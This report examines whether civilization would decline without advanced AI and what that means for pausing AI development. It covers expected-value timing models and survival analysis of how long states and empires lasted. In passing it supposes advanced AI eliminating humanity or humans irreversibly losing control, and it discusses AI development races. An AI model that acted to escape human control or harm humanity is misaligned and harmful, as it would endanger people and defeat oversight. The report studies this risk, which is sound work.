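# How likely civilization is to collapse without advanced AI, and what that implies for pausing AI

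## The claim that civilization may not last without AI

An AI pause is an enforced halt or delay in developing more capable AI, either for a set period or indefinitely. Its supporters fear that future systems could destroy humanity, and they want more time to prevent it. Many objections are practical: governments may fail to enforce a pause, rival countries may ignore it, or development may speed up sharply once it ends. Another objection applies even if a pause works. If civilization would probably collapse or decay without advanced AI, holding AI back is also dangerous, and someone who fears AI could still reasonably oppose a long pause.

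The American blogger Scott Alexander put numbers on this objection in 2023 in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarised a written debate on pausing AI and added his own views. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. If AI never comes, he thought, there is a chance of 50% or more that within 100 years humanity will be dead or "careening towards Venezuela". "AI" here has to mean transformative AI, which could change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, since chatbots were already in wide use when he wrote.

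Alexander thought synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and their parts, was the threat most likely to kill humanity. If it did not, he expected a combination of slower processes to impoverish the world and speed up the decay of its institutions. These were technological and economic stagnation, more totalitarian and illiberal government, mob rule, collapsing fertility and "dysgenics", a supposed decline in heritable traits such as intelligence. He did not worry much about any of this, because he expected the slow processes to take a few generations to reach a crisis and technology to transform the situation well before then. He expected a grim future only if people banned the technologies that could transform it. He could name two, AI and genetic enhancement, and thought genetic enhancement would be even easier to ban.

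He wrote that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much more likely to go well while adding little to the risk of social collapse, and he did not conclude that developers should rush. He also expected any pause to end. When he adjusted an online forecasting tool to severely limit AI developers' computing power, the latest arrival date he could produce for AI was 2070. The figure of 50% or more therefore applies only if AI never arrives, and most participants in the debate did not expect a pause to prevent it permanently.

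Matthew Barnett, a researcher who had warned in the debate that a pause might become indefinite, thought Alexander was inconsistent. In an email to Alexander, he argued that Alexander considered a lasting worldwide ban far-fetched but predicted a worldwide decline that seemed almost as unlikely. Alexander replied with a scenario that combined the two, in which regulation might slow progress in hardware and algorithms so much that civilization loses its capacity for technical progress before AI becomes easy to build. He said this would surprise him, but he thought it more likely than a global police state.

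Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, challenged another of his assumptions by asking him to consider that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, might never succeed. This matters for the comparison between 20% and 50% because the dangers of a world without AI count against a pause only to the extent that AI would remove them, and an AI that nobody can align would not prevent decline.

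### How well supported the figure is

Alexander attached links to his list of slow causes. David Mathers, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the Astral Codex Ten essay, called them an "incredibly slender basis" for expecting growth to reverse. One link was about technical progress slowing down, which is different from going backwards. Another described cost disease, the tendency of prices to rise in sectors where productivity lags, which Mathers noted has coexisted with two centuries of growth. Three more dealt with definitions of democracy, intolerance of dissent among American liberals, and competition between governments, and Mathers thought none of them argued that society was likely to regress. The last, on fertility and dysgenics, was largely Alexander's own argument that these threats are smaller than some people believe.

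His criticism is fair but incomplete. It removes the cited support for the slow causes without showing that they are harmless, and it does not address the engineered pathogens that Alexander ranked first.

Ben Millwood, another participant in effective altruist discussions, responded to Alexander's passage by suggesting that some people who work on making AI more capable, despite believing it could end humanity, may accept the risk because they expect civilization to fail without it. If so, this expectation is a crux, a belief whose reversal would change a person's conclusion. People who hold it tend to leave it unsaid, so opponents can argue about alignment or China for a long time without noticing that they disagree about whether civilization would last without AI. Millwood found the passage alarming and far more pessimistic than his own default view. He also thought the question was worth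 settling either way, because a campaign for a pause can succeed only if a pause is a viable alternative.

His suggestion about motives is a conjecture, and nobody has counted how many AI developers reason this way. *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), an essay by a programmer who went from optimism about AI to extreme concern, describes a milder version of the worry. It lists technological stagnation among the reasons for the earlier optimism, but the writer dreaded a dull future of "managed decline" rather than the end of civilization.

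Alexander returned to the subject in June 2026 in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He estimated that during a 30-year pause humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with bioweapons, a 5% chance of doing so with nuclear weapons and a 5% chance of declining socially "into oblivion". He called the numbers fake, meaning that he had made them up to avoid ignoring the problem. He kept his 20% estimate for AI wanting to eliminate humanity. If it did not, he gave a further 30% chance that its arrival would permanently curtail human potential in some other way, such as under a regime with abhorrent values. He still thought a 30-year pause was probably worthwhile, and he called pauses of around five years "no-brainers".

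### Three outcomes in one percentage

The 2023 figure combines outcomes of very different severity. "Dead" means extinction. Elsewhere in the same passage Alexander speaks of "social collapse", which people could survive and perhaps reverse. Venezuela is a third kind of outcome. Its economy shrank drastically in the 2010s and millions of people left, but the country kept a government, cities and a population in the tens of millions. "Careening towards" weakens the claim further, because a society could be heading towards Venezuela's condition without having reached it.

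What the 50% implies depends on how it divides among extinction, collapse and impoverishment, as two invented splits show. If it consists of 40 points of extinction, 5 of collapse and 5 of impoverishment, then extinction without AI is about twice as likely as AI destroying the world, to which Alexander gives 20%. If it consists of 3 points of extinction, 7 of collapse and 40 of impoverishment, then extinction without AI is far less likely than destruction by AI, and most of the 50% is a poorer world that could grow rich again. Anyone who cares mainly about the long-term future will consider the first split much worse. The difference between extinction and collapse matters less for people alive today, because a worldwide collapse could kill a large share of them even if their descendants rebuilt.

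Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make similar distinctions for disasters that AI might cause. They argue that global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilization, that collapse does not imply extinction, and that each step needs its own evidence. They also warn that a severe collapse is not necessarily permanent, and that neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a particular date makes it irreversible.

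### Terms for counting collapses

Collapse here means a large, fast and lasting loss of a society's government, economy and technical capacity. A collapse is global when it happens nearly everywhere at once. Slow decline is a loss of population, innovation or institutional quality over generations, with no single catastrophe. Most of the items on Alexander's list are slow declines. Recovery means a return to an industrial, scientifically advancing civilization, not necessarily with the same countries or institutions. Permanent loss means human extinction, or any collapse or decline from which there is no recovery.

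Historians' records rarely use these categories. Datasets of past states usually record state termination, which is the end of a state through collapse, conquest or just a change of dynasty. A farmer might notice little about a change of dynasty except the ruler's name. Counting every termination as a collapse would therefore exaggerate the danger.

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. The choice of reference class can determine the estimate. Nearly every state of the ancient world has ended, so a reference class of ancient states suggests that collapse is likely. Industrial civilization has never collapsed worldwide, but it is a single case about 250 years old, which is too short a record to rule out a substantial risk.

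### From a century's probability to a yearly rate

A pause might last six months or 30 years, so a hazard rate is more useful than a probability per century for measuring its downside. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Background risk is the hazard rate of permanent loss from every cause other than transformative AI.

To convert one into the other, suppose the hazard rate is the same every year and call it h. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h. The chance of getting through 100 years in a row is (1 − h)^100. A 50% chance of disaster within the century leaves a 50% chance of avoiding it, so

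(1 − h)^100 = 0.5

Taking the hundredth root of both sides gives 1 − h ≈ 0.9931, so h is about 0.0069, or 0.69% a year. This is higher than the 0.5% you get by dividing 50% by 100, because each year's risk applies only to the worlds that have survived so far. A yearly risk of 0.5% would give a total risk of about 39% over the century.

The same method yields the other values that a reader may want to try:

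| Chance within 100 years | Chance per year | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 10% | 0.105% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 0.22% | 2.2% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 0.69% | 6.7% | 19% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 21% | 50% |

The conversion also makes Alexander's two forecasts comparable. The three dangers in his 2026 forecast sum to 15% over 30 years, or about 0.54% a year. If that rate held steady, the risk over a century would be 42%, not far below his 2023 figure. The 2026 forecast counts only self-destruction and decline into oblivion, while the 2023 one also included decline to conditions like Venezuela's. Taken literally, the numbers imply that Alexander was no more optimistic about the worst outcomes in 2026 than in 2023, but he calls them fake, so they can't support much analysis of this kind.

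A constant rate is an assumption that suits some dangers better than others. If a process takes a few generations to reach a crisis, the yearly risk is low at first and higher later, so a pause that began now and ended within 30 years would be over before most of the danger arrived. Spreading the century's risk evenly would overstate the risk during such a pause. The risk from engineered pathogens could rise as the tools become cheaper or fall as vaccines and detection improve.

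### Why delay affects some risks and not others

The distinction between state risk and transition risk explains why time matters in the argument about pausing AI. State risk builds up with the time spent in a dangerous condition. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes from passing from one condition to another, and the development of advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence*, and illustrates state risk with asteroids. Without a means of deflecting them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Transition risk does not generally grow with the length of the transition, so there is no presumption for or against postponing it.

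In these terms, Alexander's worry is that a pause keeps humanity exposed to state risks, such as engineered pathogens and nuclear war, while the transition to advanced AI still lies ahead. The delay is worthwhile if people use it to reduce the risk of that transition by more than the risk added by the longer exposure. A pause that ended with alignment research no further along and governments no better prepared would add exposure without improving humanity's long-term safety.

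In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that stagnation is dangerous once any risky technology exists, whereas much of the earlier literature on technology and existential risk treated it as perfectly safe. Faster development can lower the total risk by bringing protective inventions sooner and by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. In their analysis, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. However, they are writing about technological development in general, and a pause confined to frontier AI would let vaccine research continue, though perhaps more slowly than with AI's help.

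This report tests Alexander's claim with a formula that compares the benefits of a pause with its drawbacks. It estimates the rates the formula needs from how long states have lasted, which of their endings were real collapses, and the records of worldwide catastrophe and slow decline. It then uses the chance of recovery to convert those rates into a risk of permanent loss. Finally, it examines the effects of the pause itself and does the calculation, first for humanity's long-term future and then for people now alive.

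## Setting up the calculation

A simple model from effective altruist discussions of AI finds when the added risk from a delay outweighs the benefit of extra time for safety work. The only choice in the model is when to build a superintelligent system, and the only goal is to maximize the chance that humanity achieves its full potential. The model assumes that if the system is aligned, humanity succeeds with its help, and otherwise humanity dies out.

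Let S(t) be the chance that civilization survives for t years without the AI, and let p(t) be the chance that an AI built at that point turns out well. Success requires both, so the overall chance is

W(t) = S(t) × p(t)

S falls over time because other dangers keep accumulating, while p rises if safety research makes progress. The best date is when the product of S and p is highest.

### When to stop waiting

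Call the background risk m, measured as a hazard rate per year. Survival shrinks at that rate, so S′ = −mS, where the prime mark means the rate of change per year. The product rule then gives

W′ = S′p + Sp′ = S(p′ − mp)

Since S is positive, W is still rising whenever p′ is larger than mp, or

p′/p > m

The left side is the proportional yearly gain in the chance that AI goes well. If that chance is 80% this year and would be 82% next year, the gain is 2 percentage points, which is 2.5% of 80%. Waiting the year is then worth it unless the background risk is above roughly 2.5%.

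This test compares each moment only with the next, so it can mislead if safety progress is uneven. If research stalled for ten years before a breakthrough, p′/p would drop below m during the stall, even though waiting for the breakthrough might still be the best plan.

The problem disappears if progress is steady. Let r = 1 − p be the AI risk, and suppose it falls by a proportion k each year. Then p rises as fast as r falls, so p′ = kr. At the best moment to stop waiting, the proportional gain equals the background risk:

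kr / (1 − r) = m

Multiplying both sides by 1 − r gives kr = m − mr, and collecting the terms in r gives

r = m / (m + k)

It is better to wait until AI risk falls to this level, and then build. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. AI risk would take a little under 30 years to fall that far from Alexander's estimate of 20%.

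The threshold depends only on the ratio of m to k, so doubling the background risk has the same effect as halving the speed of safety progress. Waiting a year adds the same background risk whatever researchers achieve in that time, but the benefit is proportional to k. Even a modest background risk can therefore outweigh the benefit of waiting if safety research is slow, while waiting can be worthwhile despite a high background risk if research is fast.

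| Background risk per year | Threshold if AI risk falls 1% a year | Threshold if it falls 10% a year | Threshold if it falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.33% |
| 0.69% | 41% | 6.5% | 2.2% |

The last row is Alexander's 50% a century, on the extreme assumption that all of it is permanent loss.

The same equation gives the level of background risk above which waiting no longer makes sense. If AI risk is 20% and falls by 10% of its value each year, the background risk has to exceed 2.5% a year, or 92% over a century. If AI risk falls by only 1% of its value each year, the threshold is 0.25% a year, or 22% over a century. Two people who agree about how fragile civilization is may therefore disagree about a pause because they expect safety research to progress at different speeds.

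However fast p rises, a pause can only be worthwhile up to a certain length. Because p is never more than 1, waiting T years cannot leave humanity with a better chance than S(T). If AI built today has an 80% chance of going well, a pause that cuts the chance of survival below 80% does harm, even if it makes AI perfectly safe. The chance of survival falls to 80% after 223 years at a background risk of 0.1% a year, and after 32 years at 0.69%. If the background risk never falls below some positive level, disaster is certain in the end, so building even a very dangerous AI is eventually better than never building one.

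### How Bostrom and Ord think about timing

In the model, m is a state risk and r is a transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if all risk were state risk and depended only on the level of technology, slowing progress could not improve humanity's chance of long-term survival. They note that Bostrom and Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, had already made this point informally.

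Bostrom still does not favour speed for the sake of the long-term future, because he thinks the transition is the larger danger. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book, reports that he judges the state risks of the world before AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI. This is a large part of why he thinks faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad. In the model's terms, he believes m is small and r is large.

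The guide also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei, based on the Great Filter. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of a civilization spreading among them. At least one step between a lifeless star system and a spacefaring civilization must therefore be extremely hard to pass. If that step lies ahead of humanity, it probably isn't a hostile AI that takes over the universe, since such an AI would be as visible as the civilization it replaced. Other dangers, particularly those that arrive before AI, would then deserve more worry than Bostrom gives them.

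However, the hard step may be one we have already passed, such as the origin of life. One participant in the reading group replied that the known risks, even together, do not look nearly deadly enough to account for much of the filter. Another pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet, in which case AI could be the filter after all. The argument is a reason not to assume that m is negligible, but we can't use it to estimate m.

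In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord compared the present to walking along a narrow ledge from which humanity cannot simply step back. He believes this is the most dangerous period we will ever face. Humanity needs to reach what he calls existential security by avoiding the current risks and setting up lasting safeguards. People could then spend centuries deciding what to do with their future. On this view, delay is more dangerous now than it would be after reaching existential security, so a pause adds risk if it prolongs the dangerous period without making the rest of it safer.

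### Converting collapses into background risk

Ord, too, counts a collapse without recovery alongside extinction. The model needs a way to give less weight to a collapse that people recover from. Let c be the yearly rate of global collapse and L the fraction of the future's value that a collapse destroys on average. Then

m = c × L

L depends on the chance of recovery, q, and on how well a recovered civilization would do compared with one that had never collapsed, v:

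L = 1 − qv

Suppose global collapse occurs at a rate of 0.5% a year, people recover from it 80% of the time, and a recovered civilization can expect a future 90% as good as if it had never collapsed. Then L is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%, and the background risk is 0.5% × 0.28, or 0.14% a year. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold for building AI is 1.4%. If every collapse were permanent, the threshold would be 4.8%.

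Extinction has an L of 1, and slow decline has its own rate and chance of recovery. The full background risk is the sum of rate times L across all these outcomes, counting each disaster only once.

The value of v is hard to estimate because a recovered civilization would also have to develop AI at some point. If it would handle that transition about as well as ours, v is close to 1. Inheriting worse institutions or less trust between countries would lower v. It could exceed 1 if the survivors became more careful, but that possibility is a weak reason to be optimistic about collapse.

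A further correction concerns what AI would do about the other dangers. The basic model has an aligned superintelligence remove all of them. Suppose instead that it removes only a fraction g. The rest of the risk continues whether or not people build AI, so it is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Only gm counts as a cost of waiting, and the threshold becomes

r = gm / (gm + k)

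If advanced AI led to excellent vaccines but did nothing to prevent nuclear war, waiting for it would do harm only to the extent that pandemics threaten a permanent loss. If AI also made some of these dangers worse, g would be even smaller.

### Assumptions that could fail

The most important assumption is that AI risk falls with time. If it doesn't (k = 0), the threshold is 100%, and no level of AI risk short of certain disaster justifies waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe models of this kind, in which each new technology carries a fixed danger regardless of how quickly development reaches it. Whether a pause would lower AI risk is a separate question from how long people should wait if it would.

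Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan models the final stretch of AI development, from systems that fully automate software engineering to systems that outperform top experts at virtually everything. In the main scenario, a month of safety research at a lab's usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger. That compounds to 64% a year, far above the 10% in the example here. Gan fitted the figure to forecasters' judgments about how much a slower, regulated path would help. The gap between 10% and 64% gives a fair idea of how uncertain k is.

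Gan's test for a short delay uses the same logic as the simple model, and Gan traces it to earlier work that includes Bostrom (2026), a paper on timing from the standpoint of people now alive. A month's delay is worthwhile when the proportion of future danger that the month's research removes, multiplied by the danger still ahead, exceeds the danger of waiting. In Gan's model, the danger of waiting comes from AI systems already in operation, which the simple model leaves out. The scenario lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. A short pause for safety research at the usual level of effort helps at the start but does harm after about month 16, when the existing AI is very dangerous and research can reduce little of the total risk because little lies ahead. If research achieves nothing and development then resumes exactly as before, a pause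 at any date only adds exposure to the existing AI.

Background risk may not be constant, partly because a pause that begins while AI systems are weak leaves less danger in place than one that begins later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, which could make risk fall after an initial rise. In one of their simulations, the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and initially rises, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The simulation leaves out any separate danger from the transition to AI, but it suggests that a decade of exposure at that level of risk lowers the chance of survival only slightly.

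The model's assumption that outcomes are all-or-nothing is easier to fix. The derivation doesn't require p to be a probability, so p can instead stand for the share of the future's potential value that people can expect after building AI. A mediocre outcome then has a value between 0 and 1. If both the 20% for hostile AI and the further 30% for other permanent harm in Alexander's 2026 estimates count as total losses, p is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, rather than 80%. A pause that reduced both dangers by 10% a year would then raise p by 6.9% in the first year rather than 2.5%. A pause that improved alignment but did nothing about abhorrent regimes would achieve much less. An outcome worse than extinction, such as vast and lasting suffering, would need a value below zero.

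### When more than one actor decides

The model also assumes a single decision maker acting for humanity, whereas several companies and governments are competing to develop AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Once the market passes a critical size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The threshold r = m/(m + k) is therefore the point at which humanity should stop waiting, but it is a poor forecast of when anyone will stop.

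Even without a race, a government or company would probably build advanced AI too early. Most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, than about the survival of humanity in general. Many events could destroy a government but not the species, so a government perceives a higher background risk than humanity faces. Suppose a government puts its own risk of destruction at 1% a year, mainly from nuclear war, while humanity's risk of permanent loss is 0.1% a year. If AI risk fell by 10% a year, the government would build AI once that risk reached 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until it reached 1%.

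Publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique cut AI risk from 15% to 8%, it would bring the risk below the government's threshold but leave it far above humanity's. This makes matters worse only if the government would otherwise have waited longer, for instance because a treaty would have come into force first. If it would have built AI anyway once the risk reached 9%, building it at 8% is a small improvement.

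### The numbers to estimate

The calculation needs the following inputs:

- The yearly rate of global collapse (c), and separately the rates of extinction and of slow decline.
- The chance of recovery (q) and the prospects of a recovered civilization (v), which together determine how much of the future's value each kind of disaster destroys.
- The share of the background risk that a well-behaved advanced AI would remove (g).
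- The risk from AI if people build it without a pause (r). Gan cites figures that range from medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers up to the 75% used in the scenario, though they cover different periods and outcomes.
- The proportion by which that risk would fall in each year of a pause (k).
- Any danger that the pause itself would add or take away, including the danger from AI systems already in use.

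## Estimating a rate from the lifespans of states and empires

The first input to the calculation is c, the yearly rate of global collapse. Industrial civilization has never collapsed globally, so the nearest large body of evidence is the record of states and empires, hundreds of which have rough start and end dates. Several researchers have used those dates to estimate how likely a state was to end in any given year. Some of their results come close to Alexander's 50% per century, but the match is misleading because most of the endings were not collapses and each affected only part of the world.

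### How survival analysis works

The researchers use survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying deaths in living things and failures in machines. The analyst starts with a list of lifespans and calculates the share of cases that lasted at least to each age, which gives a survival curve. The hazard rate at each age is the share of the surviving cases that end within the next year.

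In the simplest case the hazard rate is the same at every age. The survival curve is then exponential:

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−t/τ)

Here T is the lifespan, τ is the mean lifespan and the hazard rate is 1/τ. An exponential distribution is "memoryless", which means that a state's age tells you nothing about how long it has left. To see why, take a state that is already s years old and ask how likely it is to last another t years:

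P(T ≥ s + t, given T ≥ s) = e^(−(s + t)/τ) / e^(−s/τ) = e^(−t/τ)

If lifespans follow an exponential distribution, a 300-year-old empire has the same chance of lasting another century as a new one. The distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, and its median is about 69% of its mean, which gives researchers two quick checks on whether recorded lifespans fit it.

### Evidence for a constant hazard

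*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) studied 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, using approximate dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled in the 1970s. Their mean lifespan was about 220 years, and an exponential distribution fitted the lifespans well. In the full list, printed in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, 14 empires lasted less than a century, while a constant hazard with the same mean predicts 15. The Discover article also reports a weak tendency for earlier empires to last longer (a correlation of −0.23), so combining more than three thousand years of history in one reference class probably doesn't distort the average much.

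Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. An empire here is any state that enforced its laws on at least one subordinate state or territory. The mean lifespan was 298 years, with a standard deviation of 310. Without the few empires that lasted more than 1,500 years, the mean was 277. The median for the full set was 210 years, and a constant hazard with a mean of 298 years would give a median of 207.

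Ciliberti also ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and theoretical curves. If the exponential model were correct, chance would produce a gap at least that big 71% of the time (p = 0.71). As Ciliberti points out, a high p-value is an absence of evidence against the model, not proof of it. The standard test also rejects a model too rarely when the model's mean is estimated from the same data, as it was here.

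Even if an empire's age doesn't help predict its end, other signs may. Ciliberti tracked the size of each empire by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew and then held their size until the end, while longer-lived ones shrank noticeably over the last fifth of their lifespans.

### From lifespans to a chance per century

If the hazard is constant, the chance that a state or empire ends within a century is 1 − e^(−100/τ), where τ is the mean lifespan in years. This is about 37% for Arbesman's mean of 220 years and 29% for Ciliberti's 298 years.

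Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, gives two more averages in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He reports that the average state lasted 326 years, but the largest empires, those covering more than a million square kilometres, lasted only 155.

| Cases | Mean lifespan | Hazard rate per year | Chance of ending within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman, 41 empires | 220 years | 0.45% | 37% |
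| Ciliberti, 168 empires | 298 years | 0.34% | 29% |
| Kemp, states in general | 326 years | 0.31% | 26% |
| Kemp, largest empires | 155 years | 0.65% | 48% |

Alexander's 50% per century corresponds to a mean lifespan of 144 years, slightly shorter than that of Kemp's largest empires. A pessimist could argue that history supports a figure near 50%, because global civilization is the largest power structure of all. Even Ciliberti's lower rate of 0.34% a year would have a large effect if it measured background risk. If AI risk fell by 10% a year, building AI would be worthwhile once that risk had dropped to 3.2%.

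### Evidence that states age

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) analysed more cases and found that the hazard rose for about two centuries after a state formed and then levelled off, rather than staying constant. The pattern appeared both in 324 premodern states from the Mortality of States dataset (MOROS), built by co-author Kemp, and in 291 from the Seshat Global History Databank, maintained by archaeologists and historians.

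The risk of dying rises much less with age for states than for people. A person's risk doubles every six or seven years, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* explains, so few people live past 100. A state that survived its third century faced roughly the same yearly risk in its eighth, so a few lasted a millennium or more. The researchers found similar patterns in Europe, China and the early civilizations of the Americas.

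Kemp and his colleagues report in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which often end in succession disputes. They used both upper and lower estimates to allow for disputed dates. They also cite archaeological evidence from Europe's first farmers and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest. Both went through repeated crises, about two centuries apart on average among the Pueblo. Just before their collapses, both populations recovered more slowly from shocks such as drought. Slower recovery is a recognised sign that a complex system is losing resilience, but two groups are too few to establish a general rule.

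The agreement between the two datasets is weaker evidence than it appears, because Kemp used Seshat as a source for MOROS. He also used Taagepera's surveys, so MOROS overlaps with Arbesman's data.

### Whether the two findings conflict

An invented example shows how both findings could come from the same history. Suppose a new state's risk of ending is 0.2% a year, rises steadily to 0.5% over two centuries and then stays there. The mean lifespan is about 250 years, and 24% of states end in their first century. If the risk were constant and the mean lifespan the same, 33% would end that early. Among 41 empires, that means about 10 early endings instead of about 13, a difference that could easily be chance, but the gap among 324 states is 78 against 107, which is unlikely to be chance.

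Ciliberti's sample, with 168 cases, lies between these two in size. At that size, the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects a constant hazard only if the largest gap between the curves exceeds about 10 percentage points. The gap in the invented example is about 9 points. Ciliberti's p-value implies a gap of about 5, so ageing as strong as in the example would be a little surprising in that sample, but the test could easily have failed to detect milder ageing.

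The low risk for young states could also partly reflect gaps in the historical record. A kingdom that fell apart after 15 years is less likely to appear in an encyclopedia than one that lasted 150. MOROS may add to this bias because it only includes states whose institutions could function without relying on a ruler's charisma, which might exclude states that collapsed when their founders died. If short-lived states are missing, the estimated hazard will be too low in the first decades and will then rise too steeply.

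Differences between states can have the opposite effect and hide real ageing. If some states are sturdier than others, the fragile ones end early and the survivors are increasingly the sturdier ones. The average hazard could then level off after two centuries even if every individual state kept getting weaker.

Another theory is that institutions "age in reverse", so each year of survival raises the expected time remaining. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on theories of collapse, traces this idea to the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and the essayist Nassim Taleb. The theory predicts a hazard that falls with age, which neither Ciliberti nor Scheffer and colleagues found.

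The disagreement makes only a modest difference to a decision about pausing AI. In the invented example, a state more than two centuries old has a 39% chance of ending in the next century, compared with 33% under a constant hazard. The modern world's age is also unclear. Industrial civilization is about 250 years old, but the world of nuclear-armed states began only in 1945 and would still be young on the ageing view.

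### What counts as an ending

Which endings are counted affects the estimated rate far more than the shape of the curve does. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that extract resources from a population in a defined territory and impose rules on it. A state also had to rule continuously beyond a single city, and Kemp considered how far experts agreed that it was a state. He used Taagepera's surveys, Seshat, an encyclopedia of empires and the Correlates of War Project, which covers states after 1815, and added 22 entries, mostly Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms. The dataset contains more than 440 states.

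The dataset's end dates are the ones experts commonly give. Some mark the breakdown of a whole society, while others mark a change of political form, such as Rome's from republic to empire, or a coup that put a new family on the Chinese throne. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that presents the dataset, warns that not all of the endings were collapses or disasters. It describes a stricter version that counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years. This version should exclude most coups, but it still counts conquests, after which cities, trade and population may carry on under new rulers.

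Seshat has a similar limitation. Its compilers did not set out to record how states ended, and they included broad cultural periods distinguished by changes in material culture. When Kemp built MOROS, he kept only the entries that were clearly states.

Kemp also left out 30 societies because their dates or their statehood were too uncertain. They include the Maya, the Indus Valley civilization, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), some of the best-known examples in writing about collapse. MOROS therefore includes many endings that were not collapses and omits several that may have been. Even if all 30 were added as collapses, most of the more than 400 endings would still not be collapses, so the rates in the table would still not be collapse rates. Kemp writes in *Goliath's Curse* that most states did not end in societal collapse, by which he means a fairly rapid and lasting breakdown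 of government, economy and population together.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* gives a rough idea of the share from a computer simulation of states in the Old World. About 30% of the simulated states fell to internal crises caused by growing populations and a shortage of elite positions, and expanding neighbours annexed the rest. If the same share of Ciliberti's empires fell to internal crises, their rate of internal collapse would be about 0.1% a year, or 10% a century. Even that would overstate the rate of severe collapse, because the states that formed after these crises started out with large populations.

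The simulation also provides an argument for pessimism. All of its largest empires fell to internal crises, since few rivals were strong enough to conquer them first. A global civilization has no outside rival, so excluding every conquest from the historical collapse rate would understate its risk. Some of the conquered states would otherwise have collapsed later.

Deciding where one state ends and the next begins adds further uncertainty. In Ciliberti's data, Rome and Byzantium are one empire that lasted more than a thousand years, but each Chinese dynasty is counted separately. Arbesman's list separates Rome from Byzantium and divides ancient Egypt into four empires. Byzantium's end could be dated to 1453, when Constantinople fell to the Ottomans, or to 1204, when crusaders sacked the city and divided up the empire's territory.

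A single decision to split or merge empires hardly affects the average. Ciliberti's 168 empires lasted about 50,000 years in total, so separating Rome from Byzantium would lower the mean by about two years. Merging ten Chinese dynasties into one empire would raise the mean to roughly 315 years and lower the chance of ending within a century from 29% to 27%. Applying one rule to every case could change the results much more. If only the loss of cities, writing and much of the population counted as an ending, many successive dynasties would merge into a single long-lived society, and the rate would fall sharply.

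### Why regional endings don't add up to a global rate

Even a perfect list of regional collapses would not give the rate of global collapse. After the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half lasted about another thousand years, and China and India had states of their own. People elsewhere could preserve knowledge and eventually trade with or resettle the affected region.

The global rate depends on how strongly the regions' fates are linked. Suppose there were ten large states, each with Ciliberti's 29% chance of ending in a given century. If their fates were independent, the chance that all ten ended in the same century would be 0.285^10, or about 1 in 280,000. If they were so closely linked that one could not fall without the others, the chance would be 29%. We can't determine from lifespans alone where the real world lies between these extremes. The links could also make each state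 more or less likely to fall than it would be in isolation.

### Kemp's argument about a connected world

Kemp believes the old pattern still applies because modern societies have the same basic structure as ancient ones. He calls that structure a "Goliath", a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, describes three conditions that Kemp thinks allow Goliaths to form: resources that rulers can seize and store, such as grain; weapons that a small group can monopolise; and land that people can't easily leave. He thinks one condition is sometimes enough, but more often they act together.

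According to Kemp, these hierarchies weaken themselves over time. People compete for status, elites extract more from everyone else, and inequality and conflict grow. Eventually a rebellion, a drought or an invasion brings down a society that might have survived the same shock earlier. This would explain why the hazard rises with age, although Scheffer and colleagues also suggest other mechanisms, such as environmental damage and growing complexity.

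Kemp sees the modern world as an intensified version of earlier societies. More than half of humanity now lives in cities, which past collapses tended to hit hardest, and wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of humanity's food energy. States cover almost all habitable land. He also argues that the psychology behind war and status competition has not changed.

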